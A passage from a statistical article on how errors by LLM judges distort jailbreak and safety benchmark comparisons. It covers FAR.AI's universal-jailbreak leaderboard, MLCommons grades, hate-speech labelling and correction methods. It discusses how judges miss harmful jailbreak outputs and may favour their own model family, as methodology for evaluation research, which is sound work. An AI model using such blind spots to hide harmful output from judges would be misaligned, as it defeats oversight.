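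Both the judge and people labelled all 400 responses from Gemini and Grok, so these responses can serve as a small benchmark. The judge flagged 68 of Gemini's 172 responses (39.5%) and 126 of Grok's 228 (55.3%), an observed gap of 15.7 points. The table splits that gap using each set of human labels.

| Grok minus Gemini | First labels | Final labels |
|---|---|---|
| True gap, d | 18.0 points | 21.2 points |
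| Mean J | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| (Mean J) d | 12.0 points | 15.3 points |
| Error-difference term, b | +3.7 points | +0.4 points |
| Observed gap, D | 15.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Crossing rate | 19% | 48% |

With either set of labels, the judge shrank the gap but kept its direction. However, reviewers changed only 13 of these 400 labels, and those changes removed most of the error term and moved the crossing rate from 19% to 48%. An audit of this size is too small to give a useful estimate of the crossing rate.

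### The effect of choosing responses by the judge's verdict

These figures describe the audit sample, and the leaderboard's figures could be quite different. For Gemini and Grok, Timm and colleagues aimed to sample equal numbers of responses the judge had flagged and responses it had passed. As in the invented table of 1,000 responses, that design distorts the miss rate and the false-positive rate. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, where attacks rarely succeeded, they drew 100 random responses from each, which avoids this problem.

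A sample balanced by verdict gives a fair estimate of how often each verdict is right. People found harm in 94% of the Gemini responses that the judge flagged and 98% of the Grok responses that it flagged. They also found harm in 20% of the Gemini responses that the judge passed (21 of 104) and 36% of the Grok responses that it passed (37 of 102). A model's miss rate also depends on how many of its responses the judge flags overall.

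| Share of all responses that the judge flags | Implied miss rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Implied miss rate, Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 60% |
| 40% | 24% | 36% |
| 60% | 13% | 20% |

This calculation is rough because the researchers also balanced the sample by harm domain and prompt set, and a full correction would weight those groups too. Even so, the similar miss rates of 24.7% and 23.0% may be a product of the sampling. The sample contained a larger share of flagged responses for Grok than for Gemini, which lowered Grok's apparent miss rate. If the judge flagged the same share of both models' responses in the full test, it would miss a larger share of Grok's harmful responses than of Gemini's.

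### Does the leaderboard's ranking survive?

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the judge misses a substantial share of harm, but state that its error rates across models indicate no effect on relative comparisons. The audit is too small and too unrepresentative to support this for Grok and Gemini. It also covers only one of the four models in the headline ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three audited models, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are predecessors of the ranked ones.

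The human labels give better support for the large gap between the two pairs of models. People found no harmful responses in random samples of 100 from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, so the 95% interval for each model's harm rate reaches only about 3.7%, however many harmful responses the judge might have missed. For Gemini and Grok, people found many harmful responses even among those the judge had passed. If the newer Claude and GPT models behave like their predecessors, judge error cannot explain why they look so much safer.

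### A cut-off applied to judge verdicts

The leaderboard is more sensitive to judge error than a comparison of average harm rates would be. FAR.AI counts "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The judge's verdicts determine which attacks reach this cut-off and are also used in the cost estimates.

If the judge misses 30% of harmful responses, an attack that succeeds on every request scores about 70% and usually fails the test. The table gives the chance that an attack reaches 54 flagged responses out of 72, assuming a 3% false-positive rate and independent judge errors.

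| Judge's sensitivity | Attack that succeeds every time | Attack that succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 88% | 36% |
| 0.90 | Over 99% | 93% |

Suppose 100 attacks succeed every time on each of two models, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 on the first model and 0.70 on the second. The judge would count about 88 of them as universal jailbreaks on the first model and 21 on the second. A 10-point difference in sensitivity, which the audit cannot rule out, would make the first model look about four times as vulnerable as the second, even though the two are equally vulnerable.

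Of 500 attacks designed by an expert, 385 passed the cut-off on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 231 did so on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those totals would be very unlikely if the judge missed 30% of the harm from every attack, so it must have caught more than 70% of the harm from many of the strongest ones. The judge probably misses less harm when an attack draws out fuller and more explicit answers, in which case a single miss rate for each model is too simple.

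The judge seldom raises false alarms, so its errors mostly hide universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues are right that finding any universal jailbreak is evidence of weak safeguards, but finding none is less reliable evidence of strong ones. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four ranked models, and biology is also where the judge missed the largest share of harm in the audit (20 of 60 responses, or 33%). At that miss rate, an attack that succeeded on every biology request would have about an 8% chance of being counted as universal. Safeguards may be stronger in biology, but the judge's verdicts alone cannot establish this.

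FAR.AI also recalculated its costs with cut-offs between 60% and 90%, and the order of the models did not change. A cut-off of 60% roughly allows for a judge that misses a fifth of all harm, since 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on misses common to all the models. The recalculations do not test the effect of unequal misses, because each one applied the same cut-off to every model.

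### Clearer evidence from hate speech

A judge's error rates differed between models in a larger set of labels. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to relabel 7,838 texts from six older models that people had already labelled as hateful or not. The set excluded refusals, but no other judge had filtered it.

The judge disagreed with the human labels on 6.2% of the texts from GPT-3.5, 7.0% of those from Vicuna and 28.9% of those from OPT, an early open model from Meta. Part of this spread comes from how much of each model's text was hateful. Across all six models, the judge wrongly flagged about 18% of the non-hateful texts and mislabelled about 8% of the hateful ones, so it would disagree more often on a model that wrote mostly non-hateful text. But if those two error rates applied to every model, the disagreement rates would range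 only from about 11% to 16%. The actual range is much wider, so the judge's error rates must differ between models.

This affects the comparison between GPT-4 and OPT. The researchers sent each model the same number of prompts, and people found almost the same number of hateful texts from each.

| | GPT-4 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,836 | 1,836 |
| Texts that people labelled hateful | 312 | 310 |
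| Texts that people labelled non-hateful | 726 | 823 |
| Share of these texts that the judge mislabelled | 16.7% | 28.9% |
| Texts that the judge labelled hateful (estimate) | About 430 | About 590 |

Becker and colleagues do not publish the two kinds of error separately for each model, so the last row assumes that the judge missed 8% of each model's hateful texts. On that assumption, it wrongly flagged about 20% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 37% of OPT's. With refusals counted as harmless, both models have a true hate rate of 17%, but the judge would report 24% for GPT-4 and 32% for OPT. This false gap would disappear only if the judge had missed about 76 more hateful texts from OPT than from GPT-4, a quarter of all the hateful texts OPT wrote.

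The researchers also generated new texts with nine models and had people check 100 from each. The judge again did worst on OPT's texts, mislabelling 36% of them. It mislabelled 17% of GPT-4's texts, each time by labelling a refusal as an ordinary non-hateful text. Those mistakes would not change a hate rate that counts refusals as harmless, so an overall disagreement rate can also exaggerate the problem.

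There were no disagreements over outputs from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b, two newer OpenAI models. The judge had found no hateful text from either model in 1,836 attempts, so the perfect agreement is evidence of few false alarms on these models but does not measure the judge's sensitivity. FAR.AI's results for GPT-5.5 have the same limitation.

### Judges tested only on responses that another judge had flagged

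*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger audit of jailbreak responses, with 6,642 human labels. It tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark) on four open models (two sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B). The researchers conclude that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in such tests.

Labelling every response would have been expensive, so people labelled only those that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They labelled 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these as 78% and 22%, but it appears to have swapped the percentages, because 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 labelled responses. By the human labels, nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

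The comparison of judges used 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. On answers to unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for the larger Gemma model. Because the sample was balanced, those accuracies correspond to a J of about −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma.

The combinations contain about 137 responses on average, so the 13-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The paper also finds that responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones, averaged over the judges.

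These accuracies do not measure any judge's overall sensitivity, because no person labelled any harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed, and the other judges might have missed those too. The judges' overall false-positive rates are also unknown, because the sample leaves out plain refusals, which a judge would usually label correctly.

The selection also affects the headline result that judges do "slightly better than a coin flip". StrongREJECT flagged every response in the sample, so it would score exactly 50% on the balanced version, no matter how accurate it was on all responses. A judge that tended to agree with StrongREJECT would also score close to 50%. The result therefore describes how well these judges sort responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful.

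A judge's error rates can still differ between models because some models may write harmless responses that look harmful more often than others. Suppose a judge flags half of these responses and no other harmless ones. If they make up 20% of one model's harmless responses and 5% of another's, the judge's false-positive rates are 10% and 2.5%. When harm is rare, almost all of this 7.5-point difference appears in the observed gap between the models' harm rates.

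The researchers also corrected the success rates of several attack methods by multiplying each by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. In one comparison, the method with the highest judged success rate had the lowest rate after correction. Multiplying by precision removes the false positives and leaves s p, the share of responses that are both harmful and flagged by the judge. A difference in sensitivity would still distort the corrected rates.

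### MLCommons and the fixed reference model

Maple and colleagues measured the judge for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark on 859 human-labelled responses. It passed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the non-violating ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.836, a false-positive rate of 0.379 and a J of 0.457. They tuned the judge to miss little harm, which tends to increase false alarms.

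The researchers do not break these rates down by model, and the human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled 40 responses with a reliability of 0.88, but one person labelled the rest. The researchers also used the labels to choose between candidate judges, and a judge usually looks somewhat better on the data used to select it than on new data.

The false-positive rate measured in the audit cannot hold on the benchmark itself, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses. It flagged only 11.08% of the responses to plain prompts and 18.65% of the responses to jailbreaks. For plain prompts about violent crime, it flagged 3 of 192 responses (1.56%), so its false-positive rate on those responses must have been only a few percent, less than a tenth of the rate in the audit. The same judge with the same settings can therefore have very different error rates on different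 sets of responses.

MLCommons grades each model by dividing its judged harm rate by that of a fixed reference model. Maple and colleagues argue that this cancels part of the error common to all models, but they warn that errors may vary between models and may not cancel.

Even when a judge has the same error rates on every model, its false positives pull the ratio between two models' observed rates toward 1. With a sensitivity of 0.836 and a false-positive rate of 0.379 on every model, observed rates would lie between 37.9% and 83.6%. No model's rate could then be more than about 2.2 times the reference's, so none could receive a "Poor" grade, which requires a ratio of at least 3.

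Suppose the judge has a more realistic false-positive rate of 8%, the reference model is harmful 5% of the time, and another model is harmful 15% of the time. The true ratio of 3 would be rated "Poor", but the observed rates are 11.8% and 19.3%, a ratio of 1.6, which would be rated "Fair".

Errors that differ between models could cancel a real difference. Suppose that two models' true harm rates average 20% and differ by 5 points, and that the judge's J averages 0.457 across the two models. The true gap then contributes 0.457 × 5 = 2.3 points to the observed gap. If the judge's false-positive rate is 2.9 points higher on the safer model, the error term is −0.80 × 2.9 = −2.3 points and the observed gap is zero. Sensitivity would have to be about 11 points higher on the safer model to have the same effect. The hate-speech data suggest that false-positive rates differ by about 17 points between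 GPT-4 and OPT, which is much more than 2.9 points.

The same problem applies when one model is compared with itself. MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", the rise in a model's harm rate when testers turn plain prompts into jailbreaks, which averaged 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues drew the 859 labelled responses from jailbreak tests, which they describe as much harder to judge, so judge errors on plain prompts remain unmeasured. If 15% of responses were harmful in both conditions, a false-positive rate 8.9 points higher on the jailbreak responses would produce the whole average rise.

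Three of the eight models had lower judged harm rates under attack than on plain prompts. Maple and colleagues list judge errors as one possible explanation, along with models failing to understand the altered prompts or detecting the jailbreak. They withheld each model's results for individual hazards, partly because the judge's error rate was above their target.

### Why a judge errs more on one model

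Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, for harm. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models. These false positives would make Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was, and validating the judges on other models' responses would not reveal the problem.

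Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judge errors may also vary with response length, citing a study in which judged attack success fell as models wrote longer responses. In the hate-speech data, Becker and colleagues describe incoherent text from some of the smaller models and swearing without hate in jailbroken responses, either of which could confuse a judge.

Judges may also favour their own outputs, or those of models from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too generously, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too harshly. Claude and GPT judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), earlier studies link self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge, which would explain how a judge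 could favour models from its own family without knowing which model wrote the response.

A judge may score its own responses higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference by comparing the judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgments of the same responses. A safety comparison can similarly use human labels to check the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on responses from its own model family.

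The evidence from safety benchmarks is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on risks to children, checked whether judges gave models from their own family lower failure rates. It found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge that agreed least with people.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge eight models acting as mental-health counsellors. The two judges agreed on 62% of the responses from Gemini 2.5, 60% of those from GPT-3.5 and only 41% of those from Llama 3.1. The researchers reasoned that self-preference would raise agreement on OpenAI's models, and took the lack of higher agreement as evidence against it. But if only GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards GPT-3.5, the judges would disagree more often on GPT-3.5's responses, so the test cannot rule out self-preference. The disagreements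 do show that at least one judge was often wrong, since the question was yes-or-no.

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses a judge built on an OpenAI model, and that judge found no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, so self-preference is a reasonable concern. The audit of GPT-5.5 gives some reassurance, because people found no harmful responses in the random sample and the judge's only two errors were false alarms. But with no harmful responses in the sample, the audit could not test whether the judge is lenient towards harmful responses from OpenAI's models.

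## Can more test prompts or a corrected score repair the comparison?

Testers who doubt a judged comparison can run more prompts or adjust the scores for the judge's known error rates. More prompts reduce chance variation but don't correct judge error. The adjustment that takes the least work can make a wrong result worse.

### More prompts make a reversed result firmer

Sampling error makes the harm rates observed in a finite test differ from their long-run values. This error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. The error-difference term, b, is part of the long-run values, so adding prompts does not change it.

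In the earlier example of rare harm, model A is harmful 3% of the time and model B 1%, but the judge's false alarms produce observed rates of 3.67% and 4.86%. With n independent responses from each model, the standard error of the gap is about 28.6/√n points. The expected gap of 1.19 points reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 2,200 responses per model.

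| Responses per model | Chance that B looks significantly more harmful (wrong) | Chance that A has the higher observed rate (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 16% | 17% |
| 2,200 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 4,670 | 81% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99% | Under 0.01% |

The small test is usually inconclusive, and the large one is almost always wrong.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a test needs to distinguish a real difference from chance. The eight evaluation suites in the paper contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If one model is harmful 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect the difference about 23% of the time. A two-sided test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But Kaur defines a harm rate as the rate under whatever scoring rule the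 testers use, so adding prompts makes the judged rate more precise without correcting the judge's errors. In the rare-harm example, testing with 4,670 prompts per model gives an 81% chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.

Real test suites often contain families of similar prompts, and responses within a family tend to succeed or fail together. By Kaur's formula, a suite made up of families of ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same family, needs 1.9 times as many prompts to match the precision of a suite of independent prompts. The wrong order would become statistically significant at about 4,200 prompts instead of 2,200.

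More tasks also make the wrong result more likely in Schultzberg's example, where the judge is less likely to pass good responses from a new product version than from the old one. If the new version is truly 1.6 points better and each version gets 1,000 tasks, the new version scores lower than the old one 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 tasks would raise that to about 99%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

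Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It rearranges the formula for the observed rate, r = f + J p, to recover the true rate:

p = (r − f) / J.

For the judge in the table of 1,000 responses, f is 0.10 and J is 0.70, so an observed rate of 24% gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%, which is the true rate. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for AI judges, estimating f and J from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator.

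The correction works well for a single rate when it uses the right error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge of answer accuracy with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever the true accuracy was. Intervals around the raw judged score almost never contained it.

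The corrected rate inherits chance error from the calibration set as well as from the test. In harm terms, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use is

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n_harmless + p² s(1 − s)/n_harmful] / J²,

where n is the number of test responses and n_harmless and n_harmful count the labelled responses of each kind. More prompts shrink only the first term. Suppose people label 200 harmless and 100 harmful responses from model A in the rare-harm example, where the judge has f = 1% and s = 90%. Even with unlimited test prompts, the 95% interval around the corrected rate is about ±1.5 points, for a true rate of 3%. Almost all of that comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

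Correcting the score can't reveal missed failures when the judge flags none. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, describes a batch with a judged failure rate of 0%. If the judge never raises false alarms, the corrected rate is 0 / s, where s is the judge's sensitivity, and this is zero for any s above zero. The judge would report 0% whether there were no failures or it had missed them all, and the study concludes that only independent human labels can bound the true rate.

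### Why one set of error rates cannot undo a reversal

Labels are expensive, so testers may measure the judge's error rates on one model and apply them to others. This is shared calibration. Applying the same f and J to both models gives a corrected gap of

(r_A − f)/J − (r_B − f)/J = (r_A − r_B)/J = D/J.

When both models' scores are corrected with the same error rates, the false-positive rate cancels, and the correction divides the observed gap D by J, the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. For any judge better than chance, J is above 0 and at most 1, so D/J has the same sign as D and is at least as large in magnitude. This holds whichever model supplied the labels, and also if testers averaged the error rates over several models.

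Suppose A is truly more harmful, so d is positive, but D is negative. The raw gap is off by d + |D|, and the corrected gap is off by d + |D|/J, which is larger for any imperfect judge. Shared calibration therefore increases the error of every reversed gap and of every gap the judge has inflated. It helps when the judge has shrunk the gap far enough. With a J of 0.8, the observed gap has to be positive and less than about 89% of the true one (2J/(1 + J)) for the correction to bring it closer to the true gap.

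In the rare-harm example, the judge catches 90% of the harm from each model, with a false-positive rate of 1% on A and 4% on B.

| Error rates used in the correction | Model A | Model B | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed rates) | 3.67% | 4.86% | −1.19 |
| A's, for both models | 3.00% | 4.34% | −1.34 |
| B's, for both models | −0.38% | 1.00% | −1.38 |
| Each model's own | 3.00% | 1.00% | +2.00 |

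The negative rate in the third row is a useful warning, but software may hide it. Lee and colleagues' published code replaces negative values with zero. A report would then show a harm rate of 0% for A, the more harmful model, and the correct rate of 1% for B.

Dividing by J increases the gap and its sampling error by the same factor, so the wrong order looks just as certain as before. Only the uncertainty in J can widen the interval relative to the gap.

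Fiedler derives the size of the error when all the labels come from one model. Let that model be B. Its own corrected rate is right on average, and A's is wrong by

[p_A (s_A − s_B) + (1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B)] / J_B.

The bracket is the error term in Schultzberg's formula with B as the reference. Shared calibration doesn't remove this term but divides it by J_B, so an error term of 3 points becomes 6 when J_B is 0.5. For the table above, the formula gives −0.97 × 3 / 0.86 = −3.4 points, which lowers A's corrected rate from 3.00% to −0.38%.

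### When reuse is justified

Lee and colleagues state that testers can reuse error rates only when the probability of each verdict, given the true label, is the same in the calibration set and the test set. For harm judgments, this means that s and f must not change. The main attraction of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the share of harmful responses may change. Lee and colleagues simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while several rival methods did not.

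They justify the assumption by noting that testers usually run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets. But the responses can still differ. They acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could affect the judge differently across datasets and break the assumption. Such differences can be large, as when GPT-5-mini labelled hate speech and mislabelled 29% of OPT's texts but 6% of GPT-3.5's.

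As a partial remedy, they also suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of responses, such as short and long ones, and correcting within each group. For the judge that catches every harmful recipe in a list and half of those in a story, this would work if format were the only thing besides true harm that affected its verdicts. Testers could then label one model's lists and stories and use the resulting error rates to correct another model's score. If the second model's stories were also subtler than the first's, the corrected comparison would again be biased.

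*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a judge to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews were similar. On a calibration set built around AI-written reviews, the judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The study assumed that these rates also held for pairs of human reviews, an assumption the researchers call plausible but untested. Their confidence intervals account for chance in the calibration set and in the choice of papers, but not for the judge behaving differently on human reviews. If its false-positive rate were 2 points higher there, the corrected share of similar pairs would be up to 2.4 points too high (2 / 0.839).

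Reuse can also work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied 14 language models that wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged one another's feedback. The judges approved over 96% of valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. The study fitted a regression that models each judge's two error rates, using human labels for five of the writing models. The regression estimated the share of valid feedback with a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points. The best way of combining the judges' votes had a maximum error of 2.8 points, according to the project's web page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*.

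This supports pooling labels over several models more than borrowing them from one. People had labelled feedback from only six writers, and the labelling for five of them took about 200 person-hours. Two errors of 1.2 points in opposite directions would also distort the gap between two models by 2.4 points.

### Fiedler's test on exam answers

Fiedler also tested shared calibration on the exam answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The answers had no harm labels, so although the algebra also applies to safety comparisons, the errors there may differ in size. A positive gap here means Gemma 3 is more accurate.

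There were 1,290 usable questions in mathematics, 717 in biology, 1,101 in law and 963 in engineering. A random third of each subject's questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set. For shared calibration, Fiedler treated Qwen as an established model that already had labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without any, and so used Qwen's error rates for both.

In biology, Gemma 3 had a true lead of 4.8 points, but Mistral Large's raw scores showed a deficit of 12.7. The shared correction enlarged that deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3) because it divides the raw gap by the judge's J on Qwen. Mistral Large's J was 0.382, and −12.7 / 0.382 is −33.2, which matches the corrected gap apart from rounding and the use of a median over resampled data. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.528, and the same division turned a raw gap of −11.5 points into −21.8.

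Splitting both judges' raw gaps into their parts shows that the two reversals had the same source.

| Contribution to Gemma 3's judged lead, in points | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead, shrunk by the mean J | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Difference in the share of correct answers passed | −18.0 | −17.0 |
| Difference in the share of wrong answers passed | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Predicted gap | −15.6 | −12.2 |
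| Observed gap | −12.7 | −11.5 |

Differences in sensitivity caused both reversals, because Gemma 4 31B, like Mistral Large, passed a much larger share of Qwen's correct answers than of Gemma 3's. The difference in specificity made the reversals slightly smaller. The judges had low specificity on Gemma 3, which Fiedler emphasizes, meaning that they passed many of its wrong answers and so raised its score.

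Low specificity does matter when correcting the score. Mistral Large rejected only 39.5% of Qwen's wrong answers, so J was 0.382 despite a sensitivity of 0.988. Dividing by that J multiplied the wrong gap by 2.6.

The corrected scores for the individual models were also inaccurate. Gemma 3's corrected accuracy was 24.4%, but its true accuracy was 76.6%. Qwen's was 57.7% instead of 71.8%, even though the correction used Qwen's own labels. Given the calibration error rates, Mistral Large should have passed 88.0% of Qwen's test answers, but it passed 82.6%. Dividing by J turned that 5.4-point gap into a 14-point error.

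### Correction with labels from each model

If testers label a sample of responses from every model, they can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula with each model's own s and f instead of borrowed error rates. Schultzberg notes that this removes the bias.

Prediction-powered estimation uses the same labels differently. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = h + λ (r − r_lab).

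Here h is the share of the labelled responses that people found harmful, r_lab is the share of those responses that the judge flagged, and r is the share of the model's other responses that it flagged. The weight λ sets how much the judge's flags affect the estimate. If people find harm in 12% of the labelled responses, and the judge flags 15% of them and 18% of the rest, then with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 12 + 0.5 × (18 − 15) = 13.5%.

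If the labelled responses are a random sample from the same model on the same prompts, r and r_lab are equal on average, so the bracket averages zero and the estimate averages p, whatever the judge's error rates. PPI++, the version Fiedler used, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With many unlabelled responses, the best λ is about p(1 − p)J / [r(1 − r)], which approaches zero as J does. When J is close to zero, the estimate therefore relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero.

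This protection disappears if the labels come from another model, C. The estimate for A is then p_C + λ(r_A − r_C) on average. Even if the judge's error rates are identical on the two models, r_A − r_C equals J(p_A − p_C), so only λ = 1/J gives the right answer. Fiedler shows that with this value the estimate is algebraically the same as the Rogan-Gladen one. Sharing calibration in this way therefore requires dividing by J, because the judge's errors shrink the gap between the models by that factor.

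The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals for the two methods that use labels from both models. Each of those methods used twice as many labels as shared calibration.

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Shared | Own error rates | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |
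| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−4.5 to +6.8) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −5.6 (−24.5 to +12.9) | +0.9 (−4.5 to +6.4) |
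| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.7 (−1.0 to +10.2) |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.3 (−11.8 to +17.4) | +5.4 (−0.1 to +11.0) |

Shared calibration moved the estimate further from the truth in all eight comparisons. This happened in mathematics even though the difference in J between the models was compatible with zero, so checking for a difference in J can miss a bias. With Mistral Large, Fiedler's bias formula predicts that Gemma 3's corrected mathematics score will be 5.4 points too low. The score was about 7 points too low, and Fiedler attributes the gap between the two figures to chance in the calibration set.

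The raw gaps for Mistral Large in law and Gemma 4 31B in engineering are the two lucky matches from earlier, where the judge's errors on the two models being compared cancelled. In law, J was only 0.18, so the shared correction multiplied the gap by about five and it no longer matched.

Correcting with each model's own error rates removed the false confidence. All eight intervals contain the true gap, but they also contain zero, and the biology intervals are too wide to use. With Mistral Large, the biology interval runs from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Comparing the two models on the 239 calibration questions used there, with the answer key alone, would have given an interval of roughly ±8 points.

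Prediction-powered estimation did best overall. Its estimate was closer to the truth than the raw gap in six of the eight comparisons, and six of its intervals contain the true gap. The two exceptions are in biology, where its estimates had the right direction but overstated Gemma 3's lead by about 9 points. The judge's J on Gemma 3 was so low that λ was below 0.1 with Mistral Large, so the estimate was little more than Gemma 3's score on the labelled questions. Gemma 3 probably did better on this labelled third of the questions than on the rest. The estimates for both judges used the same labelled questions, so the second miss is not independent evidence against the method.

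With half as many labels from each model, prediction-powered estimation required the same amount of labelling as shared calibration. Its estimates were similar but had wider intervals, and one of the two biology intervals (+4.2 to +22.4, with Gemma 4 31B) then barely included the true value. For the same amount of labelling, a small sample from each model worked better than a large sample from one.

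### The simulation and the savings from sharing

Fiedler's simulation shows that these failures do not depend on peculiarities of the exam data. The true gap between the models was 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model. In one set of runs, J stayed at 0.3 on model A and rose from 0.3 to 0.6 on model B. When J on B reached 0.6, the judge was 15 percentage points more accurate on each kind of answer from B than from A.

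Even when J was equal on both models, the raw gap was too small, because a J of 0.3 shrinks a 5-point gap to 1.5 points. The shared correction became more biased as model B became easier to judge. Once the models' J values differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Prediction-powered intervals kept their coverage close to the nominal 95%.

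In the other set of runs, Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality but kept J 0.05 higher on B than on A. Even that small difference made the shared correction's intervals too narrow at moderate J, and the problem was worse at low J. Using each model's own error rates removed much of the bias, but the estimates were noisier than the prediction-powered ones.

Fiedler points out that sharing error rates between models saves less labeling than promised, because testers need labels from each model to find out whether sharing is safe. After that check, testers could reuse the error rates in later evaluations of the same models. A new model version would need its own check, because its responses might differ in ways that affect the judge.

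### How many labels a rare harm needs

If people have to label responses from every model anyway, testers may not need the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise rate than using the same number of human labels on a random sample and counting the results. For a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity, the corrected rate is more precise at some true rates only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

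The same condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a true harm rate of 1%, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats counting only if the judge's false-positive rate is below about 0.7%. In the rare-harm example, the judge's false-positive rate on model B is 4%.

In that example, people must label approximately the following number of randomly chosen responses from each model before the expected 2-point gap becomes statistically significant. This assumes that the judge scores unlimited further responses.

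| Method | Labelled responses per model |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 375 |
| Rogan-Gladen with each model's own error rates | 650 |
| Prediction-powered estimation | 180 |

These figures come from the variance formulas and a normal approximation, which is crude when a sample of 375 contains only about four harmful responses from B. Their ordering is still informative. A judge with 4% false positives adds more noise than information when testers divide by J, but using it only to adjust the human count saves about half the labels.

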